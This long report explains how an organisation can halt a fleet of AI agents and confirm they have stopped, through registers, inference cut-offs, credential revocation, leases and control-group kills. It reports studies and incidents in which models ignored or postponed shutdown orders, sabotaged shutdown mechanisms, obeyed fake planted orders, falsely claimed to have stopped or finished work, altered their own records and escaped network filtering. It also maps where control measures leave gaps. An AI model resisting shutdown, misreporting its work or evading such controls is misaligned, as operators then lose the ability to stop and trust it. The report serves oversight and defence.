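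Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports a survey of 228 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Only 36% said their organisations gave agents dedicated identities, while 43% said they used shared or generic accounts and 31% said they let agents operate under a person's identity. Many organisations used several of these approaches at once. If 20 agents share an account, the identity system lists one account, and disabling it cuts off all 20 along with anything else that depends on it.

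Agents that employees build in third-party services are even harder to find. A sales manager, for example, might create one in the company's customer database service with their own access. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026), such an agent may have no identity of its own, in which case the logs show the employee's name. The agent also runs on the service's machines, so a scan of company computers would miss it. The article is based on data from Nudge Security, a vendor, whose customers' agents ran on 15 different platforms. To find all such agents, a company would have to check the administration page of each service it uses.

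**Scanning hosts.** A host scan looks for agents on the computers themselves. An ordinary software inventory lists installed products, so it can miss an agent that is only a script of a few dozen lines. Canale and Soulis therefore combined several kinds of evidence, including whether a program was connected to a known AI service and also running commands. They tested their scanner on 12 synthetic agents, five times each, and it detected every one in most of the runs. A simpler check for the names of known agent programs found none of them.

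Identifying agents by behaviour alone produced false alarms in a test by Canale and Soulis. They wrote three ordinary programs that behaved exactly like agents but contacted services with no AI, and two behaviour-only rules flagged all three. An operator who relied on such a rule during a stop might shut down a software update or a backup.

Their scanner missed an agent that ran for five seconds and exited before the scan, one inside a Linux system running within Windows, and one that reached its model through an unlisted intermediary. It detected an agent that connected only intermittently in about one scan in three. If each scan had an independent one-in-three chance, ten scans would miss that agent only about 2% of the time:

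(2/3)^10 ≈ 0.017.

In the tests, though, detection depended on how the scanner's regular schedule lined up with the agent's. Scans at irregular intervals would come closer to the independence this calculation assumes. Canale and Soulis ran all the tests on one workstation and corrected the scanner after seeing some of the results, so the scanner may do worse on a real company's network.

### How many organisations know what they run

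The most careful evidence comes from US government agencies, which have had to report their uses of AI since 2022. Their inventories cover AI applications in general, not only agents, but compiling them involves many of the same problems as listing agents.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, examined the AI inventory at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, which listed 126 active uses in June 2025. The auditors found that the inventory left out several AI tools that officials said the agency had contracted to help build criminal cases. Eleven uses had taken at least a year or two to appear. Work on a system to identify possible insider threats began in November 2022, but the system did not enter the inventory until June 2025. Officials attributed some of the delays to changing rules about what to include.

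Those rules can greatly change the count. NASA listed 18 uses of AI in 2024 and 425 in 2025, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. A spokeswoman said NASA's actual use had not changed much and that the new total included research projects it had not previously reported. The company would have to make a similar decision about whether a nightly script that occasionally calls a model counts as an agent. For a stop order it probably should, because the script can act on customer records whatever the company calls it.

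Suppliers also complicate the count. GovCIO's *Agencies Need Real-Time Visibility to Keep Pace With AI Risks* describes a 2024 GAO report in which agency officials lacked confidence in their own totals, partly because companies were automatically adding AI to existing software.

Most figures on agents specifically come from surveys. In a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, 82% of organisations had found agents they did not know about, although 68% believed they had strong visibility. The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents* adds that 41% had made such a discovery more than once, most often in internal automation or scripting. Token Security, which sells agent security products, commissioned the survey, and *Who Can Say No?* advises readers to treat the results as rough. The question also counts only the unknown agents that somebody found, so an organisation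 that had never looked would have none to report.

Organisations that keep a register often keep more than one. The Cloud Security Alliance found that 60% used a custom or standalone database, 42% an identity provider and 34% an internal service registry. None of these surveys shows how many organisations have a complete list. To measure that, a researcher would need to compare each organisation's list with one known to be complete.

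### Estimating how many agents are missing

A register may be incomplete if the party under inspection supplies the list, as happened when the FMLN left its secret caches out of its weapons inventory. If an agent has to register its own subagents, every check against the register will miss any it leaves out. A bug in the harness would have the same effect as deliberate omission. Billing records help because the model provider compiles them for its own reasons.

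Suppose the company's register lists 400 agents and the billing records show 380, with 342 appearing in both. The register therefore has 58 agents that the billing records lack, and the billing records have 38 that the register lacks. Together the two lists contain

400 + 380 − 342 = 438 agents.

The company now has 38 more agents to stop than its register showed. It can also estimate how many agents are on neither list with capture–recapture, a method biologists developed to count wild animals. A biologist catches some fish in a lake, marks and releases them, and later catches a second batch. If 90% of the second batch have marks, the first catch probably included about 90% of the fish in the lake.

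Here, the register contains 342 of the 380 agents in the billing records, or 90%. If it also contains 90% of all the agents, the total is

400 × 380 / 342 ≈ 444.

That leaves about 6 agents on neither list. The usual formula for sampling error, which covers only chance, gives a range of roughly 1 to 12.

The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that an agent in the billing records is as likely to be in the register as any other agent. It also assumes that the company has matched the lists correctly and removed agents that finished earlier. If 20 of the 58 agents found only in the register had already finished, removing them would lower the estimated total to about 422.

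Independence is the hardest condition to meet. An agent that an engineer starts with the approved launcher gets a register entry and a company billing key at the same time. One that an employee builds with a personal account gets neither. Suppose 320 of the agents came from the approved launcher and always appear in both lists. Among the rest, the register has 80, the billing records have 60, and 22 are in both. Applying the same method to this group alone gives

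80 × 60 / 22 ≈ 218.

The total would then be about 538, with 100 agents in neither list instead of 6. Both estimates fit the same counts of 400, 380 and 342. Even the higher estimate would leave out any agents that had no chance of appearing in either list, such as those running in an external service that pays for its own inference.

The company should therefore treat the estimate of 6 as a likely minimum. A host scan would give the company a third list. If the scan found 15 agents on neither of the other two lists, the company would know the estimate was too low.

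## Cutting agents off so that the halt does not depend on their cooperation

The company can order its 400 agents to stop, or it can cut off the inference they need to continue. Compliance with an order is harder to verify, because every harness has to receive the order and act on it correctly, which leaves 400 separate halts to check. With inference cut off, the company mainly has to check that the machines running the model refuse requests from the migration. An engineer can test this by sending such a request and seeing whether it fails, but can't test an agent's promise to stop in the same way.

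A cut-off can also stop agents that are missing from the register, if they rely on the inference or credentials being cut off. But a fault in one shared control could leave every agent running.

Ceasefire negotiators separate fighters from their weapons for a similar reason. Once the weapons are in a locked store, an inspector can check the lock and count the weapons without relying on each fighter's word. This does not address weapons that fighters have hidden, just as cutting off the company's inference does not stop an agent that has another source of inference.

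### OpenAI's Control Room

On 9 November 2026 OpenAI announced a system that stops models by refusing them inference. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes it as connecting every research workload that uses inference, including agents in training and evaluation. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* sets out how it works:

1. When a researcher starts a job, such as a training run, the job's code requests an identifier from Control Room. OpenAI requires an approved safety case, an evidence-based argument that the work is safe, for any research job that runs agents.
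2. The job attaches the identifier to each request for model output.
3. The inference engine, which is the model running on its chips, checks with Control Room before it fulfils the request.
4. To stop the job, a person or a monitoring system sends Control Room the identifier, and Control Room records the job as terminated.
5. Every engine then refuses new requests with that identifier, whichever model they are for.

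The identifier is necessary because one job may use several models on different engines, and one engine may serve several jobs. Switching off an engine would interrupt other people's work and might stop only part of the job.

The stop can take up to 35 seconds after Control Room receives the order. OpenAI attributes the delay to a cache, a temporary store of recent permissions, which it needs because of the volume of requests. OpenAI is working to eliminate the delay. If the company had the same system and each agent received a reply every five seconds, 400 agents could receive another 2,800 replies before the last refusal took effect.

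If Control Room fails because of a bug or sabotage, the engines refuse all requests until it works again. Engineers call this failing closed. It means an attacker can't keep a job running by disabling the system that would stop it. At the time of the announcement, this protection covered all research jobs that used OpenAI's most advanced models, and the company expected to extend it to the rest within days.

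OpenAI put the stop mechanism at the inference engine rather than in the code of each job. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that researchers change job code often and many teams run it, whereas inference passes through a few uniform code paths. A check at the engine works even when an experiment's own code is broken.

### What Control Room leaves out

The 35 seconds do not include the time needed to notice a problem and decide to act. An incident at OpenAI in September 2026 shows how long that can take. An agent in training used a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses, to contact an outside chatbot. According to Diario TI, a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but did not. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model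 Work* reports that this caused confusion about whether anyone should stop the run, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours later.

A working Control Room could have removed most of that delay, but only if somebody had sent the order. Even then, the agent would still have had the first 15 minutes to act. OpenAI has since automated the decision to stop in at least one case. A training job now stops if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

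Refusing inference also leaves the job's own code running. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) notes that a stopped job can keep requesting output, though the engine refuses each request. Any ordinary program the job started earlier can also keep running.

Control Room also cannot stop a model that runs outside it. The company in the example would have the same problem if an agent ran a model on an employee's laptop. OpenAI continuously searches its research infrastructure for engines started without Control Room or with the connection to it disabled. Its public products run on separate infrastructure. OpenAI says it can take models down quickly there, but doesn't say how quickly.

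CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI has not published how often it has used Control Room or how many stops were false alarms. The design is a good way to stop an agent or harness that ignores a stop order, but there is little public evidence of how it performs when several systems fail at once.

### Revoking credentials

Programs that agents have already started may still hold credentials, so the company needs to revoke these as well. An operator revokes a credential by cancelling it at the system that issued it. This may not take effect at once, because the service that receives the credential might never check whether it is still valid.

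Many services accept signed tokens, which contain the holder's identity and permissions, an expiry time, and the issuer's digital signature. The payment processor can check all of these itself without contacting the issuer about every request. But revocation changes a record at the issuer, not the token. If the issuer created a 60-minute token at 4.59 p.m. and the company revoked it at 5 p.m., a processor that did not check for revocation would accept it until 5.59 p.m.

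The processor could close this gap by checking with the issuer on every request, but this would add some delay, and the processor would refuse everyone if the issuer went down. Alternatively, the issuer could send the processor a list of revoked tokens every few minutes. Both methods put the barrier at the service that carries out the action, where Zhu and Wang found that it worked.

The company should block new tokens first, because programs often hold a second, longer-lived credential that they can exchange for a fresh token when the old one is about to expire. If the company revokes only the current token, the program can get another. If it blocks new tokens at 5.05 p.m. instead of 5 p.m., the last 60-minute token could remain usable until 6.05 p.m.

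Other credentials, such as plain access keys, may have no expiry date and work until the service disables them. A database may check a password only when a program connects, so an open connection can continue after somebody changes the password. The company has to close those connections separately.

### Leases and machines that nobody can reach

Suppose server 14 loses its connection to the company's network just before the stop order, but can still reach the payment processor. The company can't see what the agents on that server are doing or deliver the order to them. But if it gave them only temporary permission to act, it has already limited how long they can continue.

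*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) developed this idea for computers that keep copies of shared files. A central server must not change a file while another computer may still be relying on an old copy. It therefore gives each computer a lease, which is permission to use its copy for a fixed period, such as ten seconds. To change the file, the server asks the computers holding leases for approval. If one of them doesn't answer, the server waits until that lease expires and then makes the change. Gray and Cheriton describe the benefit as the ability "to draw conclusions after a passage of time, possibly in the absence of communication".

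The company could give its agents ten-minute leases on the refund service. If *t* is the time of the last renewal, *L* the length of the lease and *ε* an allowance for clock error, the latest time at which an agent could use the service is

*t* + *L* + *ε*.

If server 14 last renewed its lease at 4.58 p.m., its agents lose access at 5.08 p.m., plus the allowance. The company doesn't need to know when each agent last renewed. If it grants no leases after 5 p.m., every existing lease will have run out by 5.10 p.m., including any held by agents missing from the register. Gray and Cheriton use the same method for a server that restarts after a crash. The server can wait until the longest lease it might have granted has run out, without a record of who held one.

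Clock error is dangerous when the holder's clock runs slow or the server's runs fast. In the first case, the holder may continue after the lease has expired. In the second, the server may treat the lease as over too early. The opposite errors only end leases sooner than necessary. A holder's clock that lost one second every minute would add about ten seconds to a ten-minute lease, but a stopped clock would remove the limit.

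Gray and Cheriton also assume that the computer holding a lease obeys it. That is reasonable for file-sharing software, but an agent's harness might be faulty, or an agent might have altered it. The company should therefore have the refund service check the lease and refuse requests after it expires. The halt would then depend on the refund service's clock, which the agents can't change.

Shorter leases end activity sooner but need more frequent renewal. In Gray and Cheriton's measurements of file traffic, keeping copies up to date with a ten-second lease took about a tenth as many messages as it did without leases, and longer leases reduced the number little further. With 400 agents, a ten-second lease would require roughly 40 renewals a second, which an ordinary server could handle. An outage of the renewal server is a more serious problem, because every agent would lose access if it lasted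 longer than ten seconds.

### The latest time an agent could still be active

Suppose the company's inference check is as fast as OpenAI's, and at 5 p.m. the company also stops issuing tokens and renewing leases. The table shows how long activity could continue through each route if the controls work as designed.

| What could still be active | What ends it | Latest activity after the order |
|---|---|---|
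| An agent using inference | The engines refuse its requests | 35 seconds |
| A program using a ten-minute lease | The lease expires | 10 minutes, plus clock error |
| A program using a token at a service that does not check for revocation | The token expires | Up to 60 minutes |
| A program already running that needs no further permission | Nothing so far | No limit |

The slowest route sets the time of the halt. If only the first three routes applied, the company could not rule out further activity until 6 p.m. Cutting the inference delay from 35 seconds to zero would not change that time, but issuing 30-minute tokens would make it half an hour earlier.

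The last row has no limit. An agent might have started a program at 4.59 p.m. to merge records in a file on server 14. The program needs no inference, and once it has opened the file it may need no credential either. The company has to find the program and end it, unless it set a time limit when the program started. With a two-hour limit, the last such program would end shortly after 7 p.m., as long as the limit also covered anything the program started.

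These times apply only to what agents and their programs can do. They do not cover the £180 refund, which the payment processor accepted before the stop order.

### Commercial kill switches and official advice

Most companies don't run their own inference engines and would have to buy a similar control. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* names Nvidia, Microsoft and CrowdStrike among the firms that developed kill switches or related controls in 2026. Nvidia is best known for the chips that run models, Microsoft sells cloud services and software for managing accounts, and CrowdStrike sells security software for company computers.

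What a kill switch can stop depends on where it acts. One that disables accounts could stop an agent from logging in to the payment processor, but might leave a local program running. One installed on the company's computers could end that program, but not a subagent on the email provider's machines. A buyer can use the table above to ask which of the four routes a product closes, and how quickly.

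The buyer should also test whether work continues after the switch reports success. Sanjeet (2025), a user of Microsoft's Azure cloud, described an inference job that the service had marked as cancelled. A few minutes later, the same query returned "completed" and the full response. A volunteer moderator on Microsoft's support site called this a known limitation. The case shows why a "cancelled" label is weaker evidence than a refused request, though one user's report from July 2025 doesn't establish how Azure works now.

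In interim advice on agents published on 20 August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends that organisations run agents in a sandbox, an enclosed environment that controls what they can communicate with. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reports that an organisation should always be able to "pull the plug" and halt agent activity immediately. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) describes advice to restrict an agent's links to both the network and the model, and to use short-lived credentials.

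The NCSC's approach is broader than Control Room's. If the company cut server 14's network connections, a program already running there could no longer send refunds, even with a valid token, but it could still change files on the server. The company would also be unable to monitor the server unless it kept a separate connection for engineers, and the sudden loss of contact might trigger another program. It would therefore be sensible to block the agents' traffic but leave the engineers' connection open.

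The advice applies before an incident as much as during one, because a company can't shorten a 60-minute token it has already issued, or add a lease to a service that can't check one. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, warned the same month that relying on detection after the fact would not be enough.

### The cost of interrupting useful work

An operator who expects a stop to be disruptive may wait too long to order it. Suppose each of the 400 agents processes one record a minute. If the company spends 30 minutes ruling out a false alarm before pausing them, they will process another 12,000 records, some of which staff may have to repair by hand. Pausing first is the better choice for this company, because a false alarm would then only make the migration finish half an hour late.

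On 20 July 2026, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its newest deployment models for two weeks. OpenAI reported that meeting the higher security standards that followed came at great cost and delayed its research.

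On 7 August OpenAI had to move a model called Astra into more secure environments. Over the next week, the computing assigned to models of that class fell by 59.2%, but other models took up about 85% of the decline. Total computing use barely changed, so it would have been a poor sign of whether the restriction on those models had worked.

Cutting an agent off is riskier when its work cannot safely stop halfway. If an agent is adjusting the cooling in a factory, losing inference could leave a valve in the wrong position. The operator needs a fallback that requires no agent, such as an ordinary thermostat or a person who can take over. Even in the migration, an agent may be cut off after deleting a record from the old database but before writing it to the new one. The company can reduce this risk by having agents delete the original only after confirming that the new copy exists.

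Failing closed also stops agents whenever the authorisation service breaks down. That is acceptable for an experiment, but a hospital might not accept it for agents that pass urgent test results to doctors. The hospital could let those agents continue for a fixed time during a breakdown, say 15 minutes, while staff take over. Anyone who disabled the authorisation service could then keep the agents running for that time, so the hospital would have to add 15 minutes to its latest time for a halt.

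## Weighing what the agents themselves report

Some of the company's 400 agents may answer the stop order with a message such as "I have stopped". These messages are easy to collect and arrive within seconds, but whether an operator can safely use their total as the number of stopped agents depends on how often agents stop when ordered to, and on how often an agent that is still working sends the same message.

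### Stop orders in the middle of a task

Munirathinam gave agents the routine job of checking a live server's disk space, memory, load and busiest processes, then writing a summary. After its first or second command, each agent received a halt notice telling it to run no more commands, report what it had done and return control to its operator.

In each run, the test software either added the notice to the output of the agent's latest command, as a server might, or inserted the same text into the conversation as a message. Munirathinam then recorded whether the agent stopped at once, whether its final message mentioned the halt, and how many more commands it ran.

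| Model | Channel | Runs | Stopped | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Command output | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Message | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| GPT-4o-mini, later test | Command output | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, later test | Command output | 20 | 16 | 19 |

In the first test, the two OpenAI models ran about 2.5 more commands on average, roughly the rest of the job. When the notice came as a message, they tended to finish the work, write the summary and only then mention the halt, sometimes with an apology. The channel determined whether they acknowledged the order but had no effect on whether they obeyed it. Google's Gemini usually acknowledged the order and obeyed it, but in at least three of the 19 runs in which it acknowledged the halt, it had kept working.

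The scoring doesn't distinguish an agent that is wrapping up from one that is ignoring the order. Two extra commands do no harm on a health check, but an agent in the migration could merge several more customers' records in the same time. The company would therefore have to count both wrapping up and ignoring the order as failures to stop.

In a separate test with simulated tools, six models stopped on their own in 28 of 120 runs, and Gemini accounted for 20 of those. When the harness checked for the notice and ended the loop itself, all 120 runs stopped. The design practically guaranteed that result, but it supports cutting agents off rather than asking them to stop.

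Munirathinam cites earlier experiments, reported by Schlatter and colleagues in 2025, in which several models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their task, in some cases up to 97% of the time.

### Shutdown requests inserted into recorded work

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested newer models on a much wider range of tasks. Their method turns a recording of an agent's work into a shutdown test:

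1. Take a recording that contains the agent's instructions, its replies and the results of its commands.
2. Cut the recording at a chosen point and insert a shutdown request.
3. Give the shortened recording to a model as if the work were still in progress, and record its response.

The model can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or have the harness check the request's digital signature. This check lets the model distinguish a genuine order from text an attacker placed in a file.

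Biyani and colleagues used 50 recordings from each of three collections. SWE-bench Verified contains software bugs for an agent to fix, Terminal-Bench 2 contains tasks for an agent to carry out by typing commands, and SWE-chat contains real developers' sessions with coding agents. They tested seven models at ten points in each recording, with six versions of the request:

- a plain instruction to stop
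- an emergency halt from a human overseer
- a production failure that requires the agent's computing resources
- a shutdown signal from a scheduler
- a notice that the team that requested the task has cancelled it
- a warning that the agent has used 95% of its token budget, the amount of text it may process.

This made 63,000 planned tests. Across all the models, the agents chose to stop in 96.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 96.7% on SWE-chat and 90.3% on Terminal-Bench. They postponed, refused or kept working in a combined 0.8%, 1.4% and 3.6% of tests, in the same order. The remaining responses contained no clear decision, for example because they were empty or malformed, so an operator can't count them as stops. At the Terminal-Bench rate, about 39 of the company's 400 agents would not have chosen to stop.

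The models differed widely on Terminal-Bench. The last two columns come from smaller tests without signature checks. For the final column, the researchers planted a fake overseer order in data that the agent read.

| Model | Chose to stop | Postponed, refused or kept working | The same, without signature checks | Obeyed a fake order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 73.9% | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
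| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 71.5% | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 94.1% | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.8% | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 99.4% | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 99.7% | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 93.9% | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without signatures, a model that readily obeys its operator may also obey an attacker. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for most of the fake orders, while Fable 5 ignored nearly all of them but also failed to obey 23% of the genuine requests. The company should therefore sign its stop order and give agents a way to check the signature. A signature won't persuade every agent, though. On SWE-chat, 61% of the responses in which the agent postponed, refused or continued came after the harness had confirmed that the request was genuine.

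The stated reason for the request also seemed to matter. In all three collections, models resisted the cancellation notice least. Some treated the token warning as a deadline, and Kimi K3 wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". The requests differ in several ways, so these results don't isolate the effect of any one phrase. Still, the company would be sensible to say that it has cancelled the migration and will not use any further work.

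About 71% of the non-compliant responses on Terminal-Bench, and 83% on SWE-bench, contained only the next task command, without saying that the model was still working. A company that counted only refusals would miss most of these agents. Explicit postponements and refusals were more common on SWE-chat. In 18.5% of the non-compliant responses there that the researchers could classify by reason, the model accepted the shutdown in words but selected the option to postpone it.

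### What the compliance tests leave open

In *ShutdownMod*, a model's decision to stop is only a reply. The researchers blocked any task commands the models issued, and they note that choosing to stop does not establish that a process has shut down for good. The model usually gave one response, or two if it checked the signature, so the tests can't show whether it would have resumed work later. Munirathinam observed agents after the halt, but on a job of about four steps, and an agent that has spent two days on a migration might respond differently.

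Both studies also sent each order to one agent at a time. Neither tested whether an agent would pass the order on to its subagents, or what it would do if another agent told it the order was a mistake. The company's agents could face both situations.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave better as a result. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model so often mentioned that it was being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) discusses training at OpenAI that reduced covert behaviour but also made models more aware of their situation. Some of the apparent improvement may have come from models recognising the tests.

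Biyani and colleagues used two other AI models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from a test. The average was about 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench, but 0.79 for SWE-chat, close to the 0.81 for transcripts of real use. The SWE-chat results are therefore probably the best guide to ordinary behaviour, and they are mildly reassuring because the models complied about as often there as on SWE-bench. But the two AI judges may not respond to the same clues as the models under test, and the collections used different interfaces and scoring rules.

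### How often agents report work they have not done

These studies provide little evidence of how often a current model would claim to have stopped while still working. The closest evidence comes from agents that claim to have finished a task when they have not.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files, such as the code for a billing service or a collection of mathematical proofs. They compared each agent's final report with a record of what the agent had read, counting a file as covered if even one line unique to it had reached the agent. Agents still missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs. In 53% of those runs, the agents explicitly claimed a full review. They didn't mention the gap in another 27%, and admitted it in only 20%.

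Agents that wrongly claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects that the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had covered every file. Smyth and colleagues designed the reviews to be demanding, so agents may make fewer false claims about easier work. A message saying "I have stopped" is also a much simpler report than a summary of a long review. The 53% figure is therefore only a rough guide to how often agents falsely report that they have stopped.

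*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined recorded customer service tasks in which agents changed bookings, issued refunds and fixed phone problems. One agent told a customer that it had processed a $686 refund, but the database contained no such refund. When agents failed a task, they claimed success in 45% of airline cases and 47% of retail cases, but only 3% of telecom cases. In the telecom tasks, a simulated customer could check the result independently, which may have discouraged false claims. But only one set of tasks allowed this check, so other differences could explain the gap.

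The company could try using another AI model to pick out the false acknowledgements among the 400. Advani tried something similar with five models and several kinds of instructions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65 at telling false claims of success from true ones. The models tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had finished the job.

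### What an acknowledgement is worth

Suppose that 98% of the company's agents stop, and that 99% of those send an acknowledgement. Suppose also that 60% of the agents that go on working acknowledge the order. These figures are invented, although 60% is not far from the share of false claims that Smyth and colleagues measured. On average, the 400 agents would divide as follows:

| | Acknowledge | Do not acknowledge | Total |
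|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 388 | 4 | 392 |
| Still active | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Total | 393 | 7 | 400 |

Bayes' rule gives the probability that an agent is still active after it has acknowledged the order. It divides the share of agents that are active and acknowledge by the share of all agents that acknowledge:

(0.02 × 0.60) / (0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.60) ≈ 0.012.

Before the company reads any messages, each agent has a 2% chance of being active. An acknowledgement lowers this to 1.2%, which is some improvement but still leaves about 5 active agents among the 393 that replied. If the agents behave independently, the chance that no active agent has sent an acknowledgement is

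(1 − 0.012)^400 ≈ 0.008,

or less than 1%.

If agents that keep working always acknowledge the halt, as the two OpenAI models did when Munirathinam sent it as a message, the acknowledgement carries no information and the chance stays at about 2%.

The result depends even more on how many agents stop. If only 90% stopped and the other figures stayed the same, about 24 active agents would send acknowledgements, and the chance that an acknowledging agent was still active would rise to 6.3%. The company can't estimate the share of agents that stopped from the acknowledgements alone, because a high number of replies could come from agents that had stopped or from agents that reply whether or not they have stopped.

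The 400 agents also share a model, so they may fail together. If that model tends to acknowledge a stop order and then finish its current batch, the company could receive nearly 400 acknowledgements while most of the agents are still merging records.

### Finding agents that did not receive the order

A missing acknowledgement can be more informative than one that arrives. In the example, 7 agents send nothing and about 3 of them are still active, so a silent agent has about a 45% chance of being active, compared with 1.2% for an agent that replies. The company should check the silent agents first. A silent agent may have crashed, may be running on a server that has lost its connection, or may have received the order in a form that its model failed to detect.

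If hundreds of agents don't reply, the company should suspect the channel, because the channel mattered so much in Munirathinam's first test. The company could test each channel before an emergency by sending a harmless notice through it and counting the replies.

Each order should contain a unique number for the agent to repeat. An early version of Munirathinam's scoring looked for the word "recuse", which was part of the halt notice. The test account's name also contained that word, so the software counted an acknowledgement in a run with no halt notice. A unique number makes such mistakes much less likely and prevents the company from confusing a reply to today's order with one from last week's drill.

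An agent can't acknowledge a stop order after its inference is cut off. If the company has time, its harness can first block all commands and other actions, then let each agent write one final message before inference ends. If agents are doing serious harm, or the company doesn't trust the harness to block their actions, it should cut off inference immediately.

### Learning what work the agents left behind

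The final message can also help the company find leftover work. An agent may have started a subagent or a nightly job that is missing from the register, and its conversation may still contain the details. The company should ask the agent for the identifier of every subagent, the name and start time of every scheduled job, and the reference number of every unfinished request to an outside service. Staff can look up a job called "nightly-sync-212" that starts at 2 a.m., but they can't check a statement like "I have cleaned everything up."

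An agent's report about its subagents needs particular care. Smyth and colleagues cite Anthropic's warning that its Claude Opus 5 model may pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. In their own tests, Smyth and colleagues required six models to use subagents. The agents covered more files, but when a review was still incomplete, they failed to disclose this in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. If migration-212 reports that both of its subagents have stopped, the company still has to check each one.

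Ceasefire observers have used admissions in the same way. UN observers learned where to look from the FMLN's disclosures of its hidden weapons, but could not tell from them whether there were more. Similarly, if an agent lists three unfinished refunds, the company should investigate all three and keep looking for others.

An agent's own account of its earlier actions isn't enough to settle the company's doubts. Agents altered some of their own records in incidents in 2026, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, and the *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The company therefore needs records that the agents could not access.

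## Checking processes, logs and network traffic

The most direct way to check that an agent has stopped is to look at the computer it runs on. Suppose the company's 400 agents run on 20 Linux servers, 20 on each. An engineer can log in to each server with an account that the agents can't use and look for any of their programs still running. The company needs records from the network, the model provider and the outside services to check for activity elsewhere.

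### Child processes that outlive their parents

A process is a program that is running. Every process has a parent, usually the one that started it, so the processes on a computer form a tree. In a coding agent, the harness starts a new process for each command the model requests, as Zheng, Yang and colleagues explain in *AgentCgroup* (2026). On server 14, the branch for migration-212 might look like this:

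```
migration-212 harness
└── merge script
    ├── database client
    └── duplicate checker
```

If the engineer ends only the harness, the merge script and its two children keep running. Linux gives the orphaned script a new parent. According to Linux man-pages' *PR_SET_CHILD_SUBREAPER*, the new parent is the nearest living ancestor that is set to adopt orphaned processes. If there is none, the new parent is process 1, the first program that starts when the computer boots. The process tree then no longer connects the script to migration-212.

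In the bug report *Agent shell commands survive after Cursor closes*, a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, reported that several test programs started by the agent kept running after the user closed the editor. The programs used a lot of processor time, and their parent was now the system's first process.

Some products leave child processes running on purpose. Since a change titled *Preserve background terminals on interrupt and rename cleanup command to /stop*, interrupting OpenAI's coding agent Codex no longer ends its background programs, which the user has to end with a separate command. This suits a developer who wants to redirect the agent without restarting a test server, but an operator who treated the interrupt as a stop order would leave the server running.

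### Ending a whole control group

Linux can keep an agent's processes together in a control group. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015), the feature's official documentation, explains that every process belongs to exactly one group and that a new process starts in its parent's group. It stays there if its parent exits. If the company's launcher creates a group for migration-212 and starts the harness in it, the group will also contain the merge script and its children, even after the harness exits.

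The engineer can then stop everything in the group in three steps:

1. Freeze the group. Its processes stay in memory but do not run, so the engineer can see what each one was doing.
2. Kill the group. The kernel, the core of the operating system, ends every process in it and in any groups beneath it.
3. Read the group's "populated" field. The kernel sets this to 1 if any live process remains in the group or beneath it, and to 0 if none does.

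Killing the group is safer than listing its processes and ending them one at a time, because a process can start a new child after the engineer has made the list. The kernel's group kill also ends these new children. The third step is still necessary because a process that is waiting for a faulty disk may not end immediately. Freezing alone is not enough, because a frozen process is still alive and resumes if somebody unfreezes the group or moves the process out of it.

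The launcher has to create the group before the agent starts work. If an engineer moves a harness into a new group later, its existing child processes stay in the old one. The agent must also run without administrator rights, because those rights would let it move its own processes to another group.

Operators can set systemd, the program that manages services on most Linux computers, to kill every process in a service's control group or only the main process. Its manual advises against killing only the main process, because the others can keep running after systemd has marked the service as stopped.

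### Work outside the group

A "populated" value of 0 covers only one group on one server. If migration-212 had logged in to server 9 and started a program there, that program would belong to a group on server 9. The agent might also have called a cloud function, a small program that a cloud provider runs on its own machines when a request arrives. The company can't see that program from any of its 20 servers. According to ExecutiveGov, participants in the May 2026 NIST workshop warned that isolating one computer may not stop an agent that can reach several services.

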